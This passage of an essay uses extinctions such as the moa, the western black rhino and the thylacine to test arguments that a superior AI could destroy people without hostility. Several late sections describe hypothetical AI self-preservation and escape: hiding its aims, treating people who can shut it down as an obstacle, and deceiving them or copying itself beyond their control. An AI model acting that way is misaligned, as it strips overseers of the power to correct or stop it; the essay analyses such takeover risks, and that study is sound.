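Genetic evidence suggests that moa were not already dying out when people reached New Zealand. An earlier study, using limited genetic data, had argued that eruptions or disease caused a collapse before then, which would make the settlers less to blame. In *Extinct New Zealand megafauna were not in decline before human colonization* (2014), Allentoft, Heller and colleagues tested this claim with DNA from 281 moa of four species. The bones came from five sites close together in North Canterbury, and most dated from the last 4,000 years before the extinction. A population that stays small for a long time loses genetic variety, because rare variants disappear by chance when few animals breed. None of the four species showed such a loss. For the South Island giant moa, the data supported a model of growing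 numbers about five times as strongly as one of falling numbers. Allentoft and colleagues estimated that about 25,000 of these giant moa were alive when people arrived, with a wide margin of error. A separate ecological model gave 14,100.

There was too little data on the other three species to reconstruct how their numbers had changed. The extinction happened too quickly to leave a trace in the DNA, so the method would also miss a crash in the last few generations before people arrived. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if nine species had crashed just then, after thousands of stable years.

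### Overhunting without intent

A worked example shows how hunters can destroy a slow-breeding animal by accident. The numbers are invented. Suppose that a flock of 60,000 birds grows by 5% a year and that hunters take 5,000 birds a year. In the first year the flock gains 3,000 and loses 5,000, which leaves 58,000. Without a census, hardly anyone would notice a drop of 3%. But a smaller flock raises fewer chicks, and the hunters take as many birds as before, so the loss grows every year. After 10 years about 35,000 birds remain, and after 15 years about 17,000. The number left after *t* years is

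100,000 − 40,000 × 1.05^*t*

which reaches zero when 1.05^*t* = 2.5, or after about 19 years. The flock takes more than 11 years to lose its first 30,000 birds and only about 7 to lose the rest.

A catch of 3,000 would keep this flock at 60,000 indefinitely, but only if nothing else reduced it. If a bad winter killed 5,000 birds, the remaining 55,000 would produce a surplus of only 2,750, and the same catch of 3,000 would then shrink the flock until it was extinct.

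The example overstates how quickly the birds replace their losses, because real populations grow more slowly as they approach the largest number that the land can feed. Ecologists often describe this with the logistic equation, which multiplies the growth rate by the share of that maximum still unfilled. If the maximum is 60,000 birds, the yearly surplus never exceeds 750, and a catch of 5,000 a year wipes out the flock in 14 years.

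In another respect the example is too harsh, because it assumes that hunters catch 5,000 birds however few are left. Scarce birds are harder to find, and a predator that ate nothing else would starve before it caught the last ones. But the settlers also ate seals and seabirds and did not depend entirely on hunting and gathering, so their numbers could keep rising while moa grew scarce. They could go on killing any moa they happened to meet.

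Estimates for real moa suggest similarly modest hunting. Perry's team calculated that 100 settlers, increasing by 1% a year, could have wiped out 58,000 moa within 200 years by taking about five birds per person per year. That is 500 birds in the first year, less than 1% of the total. Tomlinson, Lomolino and colleagues modelled six species in *Was extinction of New Zealand's avian megafauna an unavoidable consequence* and found that people probably took only 4% to 6% of the birds and 2.5% to 12% of the eggs each year. For moa to survive, people would have had to take just 1% of the birds a year and leave at least half the country unhunted.

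In the University of Adelaide's *Human settlement key to extinction of New Zealand’s iconic moa* (2025), Tomlinson says the extinctions were probably an "unavoidable consequence" of settlement. His conclusion goes further than the model, which shows how much restraint the moa needed but not whether people were capable of it. He argues that they were not, given their social structures and reliance on wild food. If one family spared a bird, another might have eaten it.

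The settlers had good reason to want moa to survive. *Origin and timing of New Zealand's earliest domestic chickens* links the loss of large, easy prey to more warfare among Māori and the building of fortified villages. *Human Perceptions of Megafaunal Extinction Events Revealed by Linguistic Analysis* examines Māori ancestral sayings that refer to the extinctions, and one well-known saying expresses the fear that the people themselves will disappear like the moa.

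The extinction of the moa strongly supports the claim that ordinary aims can exterminate a species without hostility. It also shows that being far more intelligent than the victim doesn't guarantee foresight, since the hunters destroyed something they needed. Hunters with more foresight or better organisation might have saved the moa, but they would have done so to preserve a source of food.

### The loss of the largest mammals

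Moa were among the last species lost in a much larger wave of extinctions. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reviews what happened to large land animals over roughly the last 50,000 years. Of 57 species of plant-eating mammals that weighed a tonne or more, only 11 survived. Mammoths, giant ground sloths and rhinoceros-sized relatives of the wombat all died out, while very few species of small animals and plants did.

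The timing of the extinctions fits the spread of modern humans. Australia and New Guinea lost most of their large animals between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago. The losses in the Americas began between 20,000 and 15,000 years ago, while Madagascar's came around 1,000 years ago and New Zealand's around 600 years ago. Losses were mildest in Africa and southern Asia, where animals had lived beside humans and their ancestors the longest. Researchers have also found many places where people killed or butchered large animals, though so far none in Australia or New Guinea.

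Several teams have put human expansion and climate into the same statistical model to see which better predicts the extinctions. Svenning and colleagues report that people were the dominant factor in all of these analyses, while climate contributed a little in some and almost nothing in others, including that of Tobias Andermann and colleagues (2020). Svenning and some of his co-authors carried out several of these analyses, so their review presents one side's case thoroughly.

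*Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* reconstructs past numbers from the genomes of 139 living species of large animals and finds that 91% of them declined. If climate or disease had removed only their competitors, these survivors might have multiplied instead. The declines became widespread between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, and human expansion explains the pattern better than changes in climate do.

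The moa died out unusually quickly, however. Elsewhere, people and large mammals shared continents for thousands of years, and kill sites in South America span about 10,000 years. Svenning and colleagues reject the idea of a "blitzkrieg" in which hunters swept across a continent and left nothing alive. Slow losses may leave little evidence. *New evidence of megafaunal bone damage indicates late colonization of Madagascar* finds few or no cut marks on the bones of large animals in the island's south-west, and suggests that any part hunting played there was "imperceptible overkill", in which small but constant losses exceeded what slow-breeding animals could replace. This explanation is arithmetically plausible, but it is hard to refute because it predicts almost no physical evidence.

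### The case for climate

The main rival explanation is that the end of the last ice age destroyed the animals' habitats. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) describes this argument. Fully glacial conditions set in about 26,000 years ago, and the ice retreated quickly between 16,000 and 12,000 years ago. Both changes may have reduced the space available to most species. The paper also cites a 2021 study by Mathew Stewart and colleagues, who found that declines of large animals in North America correlated with climate change and not with human population growth.

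Svenning and colleagues reply that the climate had changed as sharply many times in the previous million years without wiping out large animals in particular. Most of the species that died out lived in temperate or tropical regions, far from the ice. The climate was always changing, so almost any decline in a single region over a short period will coincide with some change in climate. They also note that in eastern North America, the spores of fungi that grow on the dung of large plant-eaters became scarce between about 14,000 and 13,000 years ago, before the sudden cold spell that people often blame. Horses have done well in North America since people brought them back, which is hard to explain if the continent had become unsuitable for them.

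The moa's extinction is also a reason for caution about Stewart's result, which found no correlation between human population growth and the decline of large animals in North America. We would expect that correlation if it took a great many hunters to destroy a species, but fewer than 1,500 people were enough in New Zealand, so its absence is only weak evidence against hunting as the cause. The New Zealand case doesn't settle what happened in North America either. Moa had no experience of predators as efficient as people, whereas North American animals had lived with wolves and big cats and had a continent to retreat into.

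Part of the dispute is whether people arrived before the animals began to decline. The first people in a region leave few sites, and many of those decay, so archaeologists are likely to date the first arrival too late. *Why it is easier to date Quaternary extinctions than human colonizations* simulates how large this error could be in a setting like North America. The simulation assumes that hunters caused the extinctions, so it can show which dates would be compatible with overhunting, but it is not evidence that overhunting occurred.

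Most researchers now accept that people contributed to these extinctions and disagree mainly about how much. The evidence that people were responsible is close to conclusive for New Zealand, but the question remains open for North America. The argument from extinction holds either way, because the loss of the moa is enough to show that accidental extermination is possible. But if climate caused most of the North American extinctions, accidental extermination is less common than a simple count of lost species suggests.

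### Did larger-brained animals survive better?

If a gap in intelligence destroys the weaker party, one might expect more intelligent animals to have survived more often. Dembitzer and colleagues looked for signs of this in 50 extinct and 291 living mammal species. Brains don't fossilise, so they estimated brain size from the volume of the space inside the skull.

Living species had brains 83% larger, on average, than extinct species of similar body size. But much of this difference comes from comparing very different kinds of animal. Sloths and armadillos have small brains for their size and lost all their giant species, while elephants have large brains and a few species survived. Adjusting for each species' order, such as carnivores or primates, reduced the difference to 53%. Adjusting for the whole family tree reduced it to 14%, which was still larger than would be expected by chance.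 Body size predicted extinction much better than brain size did. In one model, body size accounted for 81% of the variation, and adding brain size raised this to 84%.

Dembitzer and colleagues suggest that larger-brained animals adapted their behavior more readily to a changing climate and to human hunters. But many of the small-brained species lived in South America and Australia, where animals had never met humans, and the data can't show whether they died out because they were less intelligent or because they were unprepared for human hunters. The study also left out birds, so it doesn't show whether a more intelligent moa would have survived longer.

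Some studies of living mammals suggest the opposite. In 2016 Eric Abelson reported a link between brain size and endangerment, and Alejandro Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues found that larger brains indirectly make mammals more vulnerable to extinction. Dembitzer and colleagues explain that mammals with large brains tend to have longer pregnancies and wait longer between births, and slow breeding raises the risk. In the invented flock, a fall in growth from 5% to 2% would cut the surplus from 3,000 birds to 1,200. Abelson later found that larger brains reduced the risk among carnivores. A larger brain therefore seems to give hunted species in some groups a real but modest benefit that is easily cancelled.

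Where a larger brain did help an animal, it presumably helped it hide, flee or find other food. No species became clever enough to make people stop hunting it. A 14% difference in brain size is tiny compared with the gap between any of these animals and humans, so the study provides little evidence about what would happen if the weaker party were nearly as intelligent as the stronger.

### Brains, weapons, fire and rats

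It is harder to say how much of the hunters' advantage came from intelligence. *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa* (Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues, 2020) offers some of the most direct evidence that it mattered. The study examined fossils from the last four million years and found that large carnivores died out faster as the brains of human ancestors grew. The extinctions were also correlated with changes in vegetation. Human ancestors probably also had more tools and larger populations over time, and it is hard to separate the effects of these changes from the effect of brain size using a correlation alone.

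*Late Pleistocene South American megafaunal extinctions associated with rise of Fishtail points* suggests that if people were in South America by about 15,000 years ago, they had no effect on large animals at first. Later they began to hunt them with a new type of stone spear point, and about 12,900 years ago the animals began to decline. When the animals had almost gone, the spear points disappeared as well and the human population fell. People may have made more of these points because they were already hunting more, so the weapon may have been a result of increased hunting as well as a cause of it. Either way, human intelligence could not have increased quickly enough to explain the change.

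Earlier kinds of human also hunted very large animals, but only the spread of modern humans brought severe losses worldwide. Svenning and colleagues attribute the difference to population density and culture. This fits Henrich's account of human dominance, since weapons and hunting methods are part of cumulative culture. The settlers of New Zealand had only stone tools and fire, but their ancestors had spent generations learning to use both and to cross an ocean.

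They also brought animals. *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves* finds that bird extinctions worldwide peaked around 1300, at about 80 times the normal rate, as people reached Hawaii, the Marquesas Islands and New Zealand with pigs, dogs and rats. These animals, and the fires that settlers lit to clear forest, may well have harmed moa. Tomlinson's harvest rates suggest that hunting could have caused most of the damage, and Svenning and colleagues doubt that fire, dogs or disease can explain the continental extinctions, because those causes would not have fallen so heavily on the largest species. But where rats ate the eggs, human intelligence contributed only by bringing the rats to the islands.

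The contrast between Africa and New Zealand suggests that survival depends on more than the size of the gap in intelligence. Modern humans were as far ahead of African elephants as they were of moa, but elephants survived. One explanation is that African animals had a very long time to adapt while human ancestors slowly became better hunters, whereas moa met skilled hunters suddenly. Holdaway and colleagues calculated that moa had at most five generations to develop defences. Location also seems to have mattered. Tomlinson, Lomolino and colleagues conclude in *Ecological dynamics of moa extinctions reveal convergent refugia* that the last moa probably lived in cold mountains where conditions were poor but few people went.

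If AI abilities keep growing every year, people will have fewer generations to respond than the moa had. But a moa population could survive hunters only by evolving or by happening to live where hunters seldom came. People can change their behavior within months if they recognize a danger, and can warn others who have never faced it.

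## The western black rhinoceros and the thylacine: use and hostility as motives

The settlers who wiped out the moa had good reason to want the birds to survive. Writers on AI give other examples of destruction without ill will, and the three best known involve atoms, ants and a rhinoceros.

### Atoms, ants and a rhinoceros

The oldest comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since around 2000. He wrote that an AI will neither hate nor love you, but you are made of "atoms which it can use for something else". The line appears in Yudkowsky (2008), a chapter of the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. A draft existed by 31 August 2006, the date on its Korean translation, Yudkowsky (2006), *전세계적 위험에 인공지능이 미칠 수 있는 긍정적•부정적 영향*. The passage is about an AI whose manufacturing is so advanced that it could rearrange all the matter in the solar system. The journalist Tom Chivers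 later took the title of a book from the line. In *Book Review*, a blog post of October 2019, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared the fate it describes with what people did to woolly mammoths and moa and are now doing to gorillas and rhinos.

The ant analogy comes from an answer the physicist Stephen Hawking gave on Reddit in October 2015. A teacher had suggested that the danger was unpredictable software, since a program has no motives and no "evil morality". Hawking replied that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". You probably don't step on ants out of spite, he wrote, but if you run a hydroelectric project and there is an anthill in the area to be flooded, "too bad for the ants". UPI (2015) reported the answer on 8 October, and Tegmark (2015), in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, reprinted it in full four days later. Hawking's last book repeats it, according to the World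 Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018).

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, also used the anthill and the dam in his book *Life 3.0*, of which *Friendly AI* (Tegmark, 2017) is an extract. He used the rhinoceros instead in a magazine essay of 25 April 2023, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023). He writes that people exterminated the West African black rhino because they were smarter and had "different goals for how to use their habitats and horns", not because they were "rhino-haters". He expects that a superintelligence would most likely destroy us in the same way, as a "banal side effect" of something else.

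### Side effect, use and removal

The weaker party dies for different reasons in these examples. Hawking's engineer gains nothing from the death of the ants, which is a side effect of building the dam. Yudkowsky's AI kills people to use the material in their bodies, as the settlers of New Zealand killed for meat. None of the three examples covers deliberate removal, in which the stronger party wants the weaker one gone because it obstructs some other aim. Any of these can happen with or without hostility.

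| Route | What the stronger party wants from the weaker | What would stop the killing | Who is most likely to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effect | Nothing | Another site or method at little extra cost | Those who live elsewhere |
| Use | Its body | A substitute, or a limit on the catch | Those who cost too much to find |
| Deliberate removal | Its absence | An end to the obstruction, or to the belief in it | Those who never get in the way |

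Taken literally, an AI using people's atoms is the least convincing of the three examples. All living people together weigh roughly 400 million tonnes, about a fifth of the world's annual steel output, so an AI could find plenty of raw material elsewhere. One reader of Aaronson's post objected that nobody will grind people down for the iron in their blood. Yudkowsky can answer that a system converting the whole solar system would not leave people out. But such a system would presumably take the farmland, water and sunlight first, and people would die from losing these before it used their atoms.

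Yudkowsky's later writing also covers deliberate removal. In an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he helped found, he imagines an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Leaving you alive would mean "a number of foregone paperclips", which repeats the earlier point about use. He adds that the AI would hide its aims until it was almost certain to win. It would need to hide them only if people could still stop it, which would make them an obstacle as well as a source of atoms.

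### Killed for horn, in spite of the law

The rhinoceros is the only one of the three examples that actually happened, so it is the only one that can be checked. The western black rhino was one of four subspecies of black rhino and once lived across the savannas of central-west Africa (Mongabay, 2011). Hunters who wanted its horn had brought it close to extinction by about 1930. It then partly recovered because the French colonial administration protected it (Lagrot, Lagrot and Bour, 2007, *Probable extinction of the western black rhino, Diceros bicornis longipes*). At least 100 were left in northern Cameroon in 1980. Reliable reports from the Central African Republic stopped in the mid-1980s and those from Chad a few years later, which left the last of the rhinos in Cameroon.

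In 1997 Cameroon had between 10 and 18 rhinos, in scattered groups of one to four. A survey in 2001 confirmed only five, and officials gave up their recovery plan because there were so few animals and the plan was so hard to carry out.

Most of the rhino's remaining range was legally protected, either as national parks or as trophy-hunting concessions. Lagrot and her colleagues searched it in the first half of 2006, on foot patrols that covered more than 2,500 kilometres, and found many snares and poachers' camps but no reliable sign of a rhino. They counted 0.14 signs of poaching per kilometre in two national parks, against 0.063 in the trophy-hunting zones. Only 18 of the 46 patrols produced usable data, so the comparison is rough, but poaching was apparently worse in the parks. The hunting guides, who spent months of every year in their zones, may have kept poachers away better than the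 parks did.

Symbiose, a local conservation group, estimated in 2004 that about 30 rhinos survived. Jackson Kamwi, an experienced tracker from Zimbabwe, noticed that the front and hind footprints in the tracks he saw looked alike. After he trained the local staff, the tracks they reported became almost perfect. One team eventually admitted to making them with pieces of wood or stones, because real tracks had become scarce and the trackers were afraid of losing their jobs. The trackers were not hostile to rhinos and would have been better off with more of them, but the fake tracks may have hidden the last stage of the decline.

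The International Union for Conservation of Nature declared the western black rhinoceros extinct in November 2011, as the BBC's *Western black rhino declared extinct* reported. People destroyed this subspecies, but other black rhinos survive.

Tegmark is right about the horns, but habitat doesn't seem to have mattered much at the end. Lagrot and her colleagues rated the land they patrolled as favourable or very favourable to rhinos. People killed these animals for their horns, so the extinction is a poor example of a "banal side effect", although it does support Tegmark's claim that nobody needed to hate them.

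Trade also explains why the killing didn't stop when rhinos became rare. Hunting for meat usually stops being profitable once an animal is scarce, but buyers may pay more for horn as it becomes rarer. In 2006 the ecologist Franck Courchamp and colleagues showed that if the price rises faster than the cost of finding the next animal, hunting can stay profitable down to the last one.

Tegmark's "we" also hides a disagreement among people. Governments and charities wanted the rhino to live, the law was on their side, and a fairly small number of poachers defeated them. Human intelligence gave the poachers their weapons and their market, and it gave the conservationists satellite phones and radio transmitters. (Poachers killed one female, Sopen, after she had been fitted with a transmitter.)

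### The thylacine bounty

The thylacine, or Tasmanian tiger, is harder to reconcile with the claim that people exterminate species without hostility, because a government paid to have it killed. It was a wolf-like marsupial that weighed about 20 kilograms. When Europeans settled Tasmania in 1803, the island had between 2,000 and 4,000 thylacines by one estimate, and about 5,000 according to the National Museum of Australia's *Extinction of thylacine*.

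Settlers blamed thylacines for killing sheep. The Van Diemen's Land Company offered bounties in 1830 and again in 1839 on its estates in the north-west, according to the University of Tasmania's *The Real Thylacine?*. When wool prices fell in the 1880s and farming ventures collapsed, the rural lobby forced a government bounty through parliament, according to Times Higher Education. The government paid £1 for an adult and ten shillings for a young animal. Most accounts say the scheme ran from 1888 to 1909, though *No need for disease* (Prowse, Johnson and colleagues, 2013) dates the law to 1886.

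The government paid 2,184 thylacine bounties by one count and 2,207 by another, and hunters may have killed twice as many animals. At the peak it paid out every second day on average, but in 1909 it paid only once. The last known capture of a wild thylacine was in 1933. The state gave the species full protection on 10 July 1936, 59 days before the last known thylacine died in a Hobart zoo, according to the University of Tasmania's *Natural Phenomenon*.

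The charge that thylacines killed livestock was largely false. Feral dogs and bad management caused most of the losses, according to the National Museum. The historian Robert Paddle argues that farmers used the thylacine as a scapegoat for these problems and for drought. A widely reprinted photograph of a thylacine stealing a chicken shows a stuffed specimen, according to a Harvard University page.

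### Did the hunting suffice?

Thylacines might have survived the bounty without other pressures. Some researchers thought the recorded hunting was too light to explain the extinction. They suspected an epidemic because the number of bounties dropped suddenly after 1905. The only direct evidence of disease in the wild came from anecdotes written down long afterwards.

Prowse and colleagues tested this with two kinds of computer model. The first followed thylacines alone, year by year, with random variation in births and deaths. It subtracted the animals listed in the bounty records and removed 46% of the habitat by 1935. In some versions, a disease outbreak between 1906 and 1909 raised death rates by up to 40%. Even with the outbreak, this model reproduced the extinction only when Prowse and colleagues assumed heavy hunting, a small starting population or slow breeding.

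Prowse and colleagues estimated that thylacines could increase at a rate of about 0.34 a year at best. Under the logistic equation, the largest yearly surplus is a quarter of that rate times the number of animals the land can support. About 60% of the habitat was left during the bounty years, enough for 1,200 to 2,400 thylacines if the island had once held 2,000 to 4,000. The largest surplus would have been roughly 100 to 200 animals a year. The bounty took about 100 a year on average, or 200 if the true kill was double. By this rough calculation, the recorded hunting was near the limit of what the smallest plausible population could sustain and well within what the largest could.

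The second kind of model added the thylacine's food supply. It linked thylacines to the kangaroos and wallabies they ate, and linked those animals to the grass they grazed. It included the settlers' sheep, which ate the same grass, and the settlers' hunting of kangaroos and wallabies. This model removed only 17% of the thylacine's range, yet it readily reproduced the extinction without any disease. It also reproduced the crash after 1905, as Thomas Prowse explains in Mongabay's *Man drove Tasmanian tiger to extinction in Australia* (2013).

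This shows that the thylacine could have gone extinct without an epidemic, though there may still have been one. Prowse and colleagues took birth rates from the Tasmanian devil and death rates from the spotted hyena, and not everyone accepts that thylacines depended on large prey. But if these assumptions are roughly right, even the best-known case of deliberate extermination was only partly deliberate. The farmers paid to have the thylacine killed, but they hadn't planned for their sheep to starve it as well.

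### Hatred or business

One way to separate hostility from goal conflict is to ask whether the settlers would have kept killing thylacines if they had learned for certain that the animals left sheep alone. They would have stopped if they only wanted to protect their flocks, but not if they hated the animal for itself.

Most of the evidence suggests that the motive was commercial. Sheep farmers lobbied for the bounty when their income fell. The recorded bounties, at £1 a head or less, cost the government no more than about £2,200 over two decades, surely far less than fencing the flocks or getting rid of the dogs would have. A dead thylacine was worth money to a bounty trapper, much as a rhino horn is to a poacher. A live one could be worth money too. Haygarth (2025) describes bushmen in the north-west who still traded in live native animals in the mid-1920s.

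Settlers also "hated and feared" the thylacine, according to the National Museum. Private and government bounties continued even though scientists and other Tasmanians knew that the animal was becoming scarce. In 1928, when hardly any thylacines were left to threaten sheep, a new wildlife law still listed the species as "wholly unprotected". There was no commercial reason for this, but neglect may explain it as well as spite does. Tasmanians' attitudes were mixed, since the coat of arms granted to the state in 1917 shows two thylacines holding up the shield.

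The bounty was probably a deliberate response to a goal conflict, and the hatred of thylacines seems to have grown out of that conflict and outlasted it. Tegmark's and Hawking's claim holds in that nobody set out to exterminate thylacines for pleasure, but only if "goal conflict" includes a parliament voting money to kill a particular animal, which is very different from an engineer not noticing the ants.

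The farmers' belief in a conflict was also enough to harm the thylacine, even though most of the sheep would have died anyway. If the farmers had been better informed, they might have turned on the dogs instead.

### How most species are lost

Rhinos and thylacines are famous, and famous cases may be unusual. For a wider view, Pedro Jaureguiberry and colleagues (2022), in *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, combined studies that had each compared at least two causes of decline. They ranked the causes as follows:

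1. Changes in the use of land and sea, such as clearing forest for farms
2. Direct exploitation, such as hunting, fishing and logging
3. Pollution
4. Climate change and invasive species, both well behind the first two

The order differs in the oceans, where exploitation and climate change matter most. It also depends on the kind of loss measured. Jaureguiberry and colleagues looked at many kinds, including shrinking populations, and most of these losses have not ended in extinction. Invasive species matter much more when only extinctions are counted. A 2023 assessment by IPBES, the intergovernmental body that reviews research on biodiversity, found that invasive species had contributed to 60% of recorded extinctions and were the only cause in 16%.

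On either measure, most of the damage seems to be a side effect of people pursuing other goals, and use of the species comes second. A farmer who clears a forest wants the land, and a ship's captain who brings rats to an island wants nothing from the birds the rats eat. Exploitation is use almost by definition. The ranking therefore supports the claim that people seldom destroy species out of hostility, and it suggests that Hawking's anthill example is more typical than Tegmark's rhinoceros example.

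It can't show how common deliberate removal is, however, because it sorts losses by cause and not by motive. The International Union for Conservation of Nature's standard classification of threats places "persecution/control" under hunting and collecting, so killing for a bounty can fall into the same category as fishing. There are other cases like the thylacine. Sheep farmers on the Falkland Islands helped to exterminate the islands' only native land mammal, a kind of wolf, by the 1870s. American farmers shot Carolina parakeets for raiding orchards, and the bird was extinct by the early twentieth century. People also killed the wolves for their fur and the parakeets for their feathers. Deliberate removal is probably a minor cause of extinction overall, mainly because few species cause enough trouble for people to try to remove them.

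### People as an obstacle

People would be more troublesome to an AI than ants are to an engineer building a dam, because people can switch off a computer, rewrite its goals or build a rival to it. Hinton's worry that an AI might see us as an obstacle is therefore closer to the case of the thylacine than to that of the ants.

*Friendly AI* includes an example close to the Tasmanian case, though Tegmark doesn't draw the comparison. A robot in a computer game has the single goal of saving sheep from a wolf. It can save no more sheep if it is blown up, so it learns to avoid bombs. It also explores, because there may be a shorter path to the pasture, and if it explores thoroughly, it finds a gun and can shoot the wolf. The robot arrives at the same solution as the Tasmanian farmers, killing the predator, but without their hatred, because nobody gave it any feelings about wolves.

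In the same Reddit session, a biologist raised the main objection with Hawking. The biologist argued that living things compete for resources because natural selection favoured those that did, so an AI that did not evolve might have no drive to compete. Hawking agreed that a designed system could have any goals, but answered that staying in operation and gathering resources would help with nearly all of them. His reply is plausible for a system with a large, open-ended goal, but less so for one with a modest task that it can finish.

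If an AI came to regard people as an obstacle, its lack of hatred would help them in one respect, because it should stop killing once it no longer had a reason. Hatred can keep a killing going after the reason has disappeared, as may have happened in 1928. The AI might also judge the evidence better than Tasmania's parliament did. Better judgement would have helped the thylacine, which was mostly blamed wrongly, but it would not help people who intend to keep the power to shut an AI down. They really are an obstacle to it, and a more intelligent system would see that more clearly.

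Removing an obstacle doesn't always require killing it. Farmers couldn't persuade thylacines to stop hunting, and traps were cheaper than fences, but an AI could deceive people, make itself indispensable to them or copy itself to computers they don't control. Any of these might end the obstruction with less effort and risk than a war. People would then have lost control but survived. Their continued survival would depend on the AI's other goals, because they could still be in the way of a later project, such as a dam.

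## Viruses, parasites and invasive species

In a letter to the Guardian, one reader offered coronaviruses, which have no intelligence, as a counterexample to Hinton's remark that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones.

### Covid

Hinton dismissed the same example when he spoke to Lazarus, because the virus is "not making decisions about what should happen". He is right by the definition of control used here. The World Health Organization estimates that the Covid pandemic caused about 15 million deaths, directly or indirectly, in 2020 and 2021. It also changed how billions of people lived, which looks more like control, but governments chose those changes, and their choices differed. Sweden kept its primary schools open while many countries closed theirs, and China sealed off whole cities. Most of the measures were also meant to stop the virus from spreading, the opposite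 of what we would expect if the virus controlled people.

Rabies comes closer to control. The virus has only five genes, but it can make a dog aggressive and fill its saliva with virus, so that the dog's bites infect other animals. Scientists had documented very few cases of a parasite manipulating a mammal, and the parasitologist Joanne Webster (2025), in *Who makes the decisions?*, calls rabies the notable exception. Covid therefore fails as a counterexample because of what that virus in particular does to people, not because a lack of intelligence rules out control.

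Hinton's answer addresses only one of the two arguments. The argument from extinction does not depend on whether the destroyer is in charge, and unintelligent things have destroyed many species.

### A snake, a fungus and introduced predators

The brown tree snake reached Guam, an island in the western Pacific, soon after the Second World War, probably as a stowaway in American military cargo. Guam's birds had never lived with a predator that climbs trees at night and eats eggs, chicks and sleeping adults. By a common count, ten of the island's twelve native forest bird species disappeared over the next few decades. Biologists at first suspected disease or pesticides. In *Extinction of an Island Forest Avifauna by an Introduced Snake* (1987), the ecologist Julie Savidge showed that birds had vanished from one part of the island after another as the snake spread.

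One of the lost birds was the Mariana crow, which survives on the neighbouring island of Rota. Crows are among the most intelligent birds, so here the less intelligent animal wiped out the more intelligent one. The snake also ate lizards and rats, so it could keep multiplying as birds became scarce, much as the moa hunters could live on other food. People have been trying for decades, without success, to get rid of the snake by trapping it and by dropping paracetamol-laced dead mice from helicopters.

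The chytrid fungus has no nervous system. It grows in the skin through which frogs and other amphibians absorb water and salts, and it can upset their salt balance until the heart stops. Ben Scheele and colleagues concluded in *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity* (2019) that this fungus and a close relative had contributed to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species over half a century. They presumed 90 of those species extinct, and another 124 had lost more than 90% of their numbers. Max Lambert and colleagues objected in 2020 that they could not reproduce the count and that the evidence that the fungus was responsible was weak for many of the species. The total may therefore be too high, but hardly anyone doubts that the fungus has devastated many amphibians.

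In *Invasive predators and global biodiversity loss* (2016), Tim Doherty and colleagues linked 30 kinds of introduced predator to the extinction of 87 bird, 45 mammal and 10 reptile species worldwide, or 58% of modern extinctions in those three groups. Rodents contributed to 75 of these extinctions and cats to 63. The same predators threaten another 596 species. Many of the extinctions had more than one cause, so the predator was not always the main one.

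An obvious objection to all these cases is that people carried the snake, the fungus and most of the predators to their new homes. Without ships and trade, the birds of Guam would probably still be there. But ships only brought the snake to the island. It killed the birds with the same abilities it had in its native forests, where birds had adapted to it. And nearly all the species that have ever lived died out before there were people to move predators around.

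The fact that people exterminated the moa doesn't show that their intelligence was the cause, because a fungus can exterminate species too. Each extinction caused by people would be good evidence that intelligence was responsible if only the more intelligent species ever exterminated others. The moa, the birds of Guam and the amphibians each met something new against which they had no defence, and this explanation fits all three equally well.

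But novelty can't explain everything. The snake did its damage on one island, and the chytrid fungus attacks only amphibians. People wiped out giant sloths, flightless birds and wolves, in forests, in grasslands and on remote islands, and changed their methods to suit each. This variety is much better evidence that intelligence (or the culture it makes possible) matters than the number of species lost is.

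None of this makes AI safer. If it doesn't take greater intelligence to destroy a species, an AI system might not have to be more intelligent than people to do them terrible harm. It might only have to spread quickly and do something they had no defence against.

### Toxoplasma in rats and mice

The better counterexamples to Hinton's remark are parasites that change their hosts' behavior. *Toxoplasma gondii* is a single-celled parasite that can infect any warm-blooded animal but reproduces sexually only in cats. In a rat, it forms cysts in the brain and muscles that can last for the rest of the rat's life. It passes to a cat when the cat eats the rat.

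In *Fatal attraction in rats infected with Toxoplasma gondii*, Berdoy, Webster and Macdonald (2000) tested whether infection makes rats less wary of cats. They put each rat in an outdoor pen two metres square. Each corner had a different smell: the rat's own bedding, clean woodchips, cat urine or rabbit urine. They moved the smells between tests, filmed from above for ten hours a night, and scored 670 hours of video without knowing which rats carried the parasite.

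Rats avoid cats by instinct. Laboratory rats shun the smell of cat urine even when their ancestors haven't met a cat for hundreds of generations. The uninfected rats in the pens kept away from it as expected, but the infected rats didn't, and some were attracted to it.

The change seems narrow. According to Webster, infected rats responded normally to rabbit urine and, in later studies, to the smells of dogs, mink and foxes. They were more active than other rats and less wary of new objects, which might also help a cat to catch them. But they held the same rank in their colony and mated as often, and illness would probably have affected both. In *Predator Cat Odors Activate Sexual Arousal Pathways*, House, Vyas and Sapolsky (2011) found unusual activity in the brain areas that rats need for defensive behaviour, and report that the smell of cat activated pathways for sexual arousal in infected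 animals.

Researchers still dispute how the parasite does this. Webster and her colleagues found that infected cells released 350% more dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward and motivation, and the parasite has genes for an enzyme that helps to make it. An antipsychotic drug that blocks dopamine prevented the attraction to cats at least as well as drugs against the parasite did, although it may also have stopped the parasite from multiplying. But other teams found that infection changed the behaviour of mice even when the parasite lacked one of the genes for the enzyme.

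It is also uncertain whether, in other rodents, the effect is specific to cats. *Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear by Toxoplasma gondii* (2020) reports that infected mice were drawn to bobcat urine when it was the only predator smell available. When they could also explore the smells of a fox and a guinea pig, they spent more time on those than uninfected mice did and showed no special interest in the bobcat. The parasite may therefore make mice less cautious in general. Mice also become ill from the infection while rats mostly don't, so the results in rats and mice could both be correct.

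A general loss of caution would still lead cats to eat some of the rodents, but it would be a cruder influence. Webster says it would have been unethical to let a cat hunt the rats, and Berdoy and colleagues never did. Their experiment shows that infected rats take a risk, but not how much more often cats eat them.

### Wolves and people

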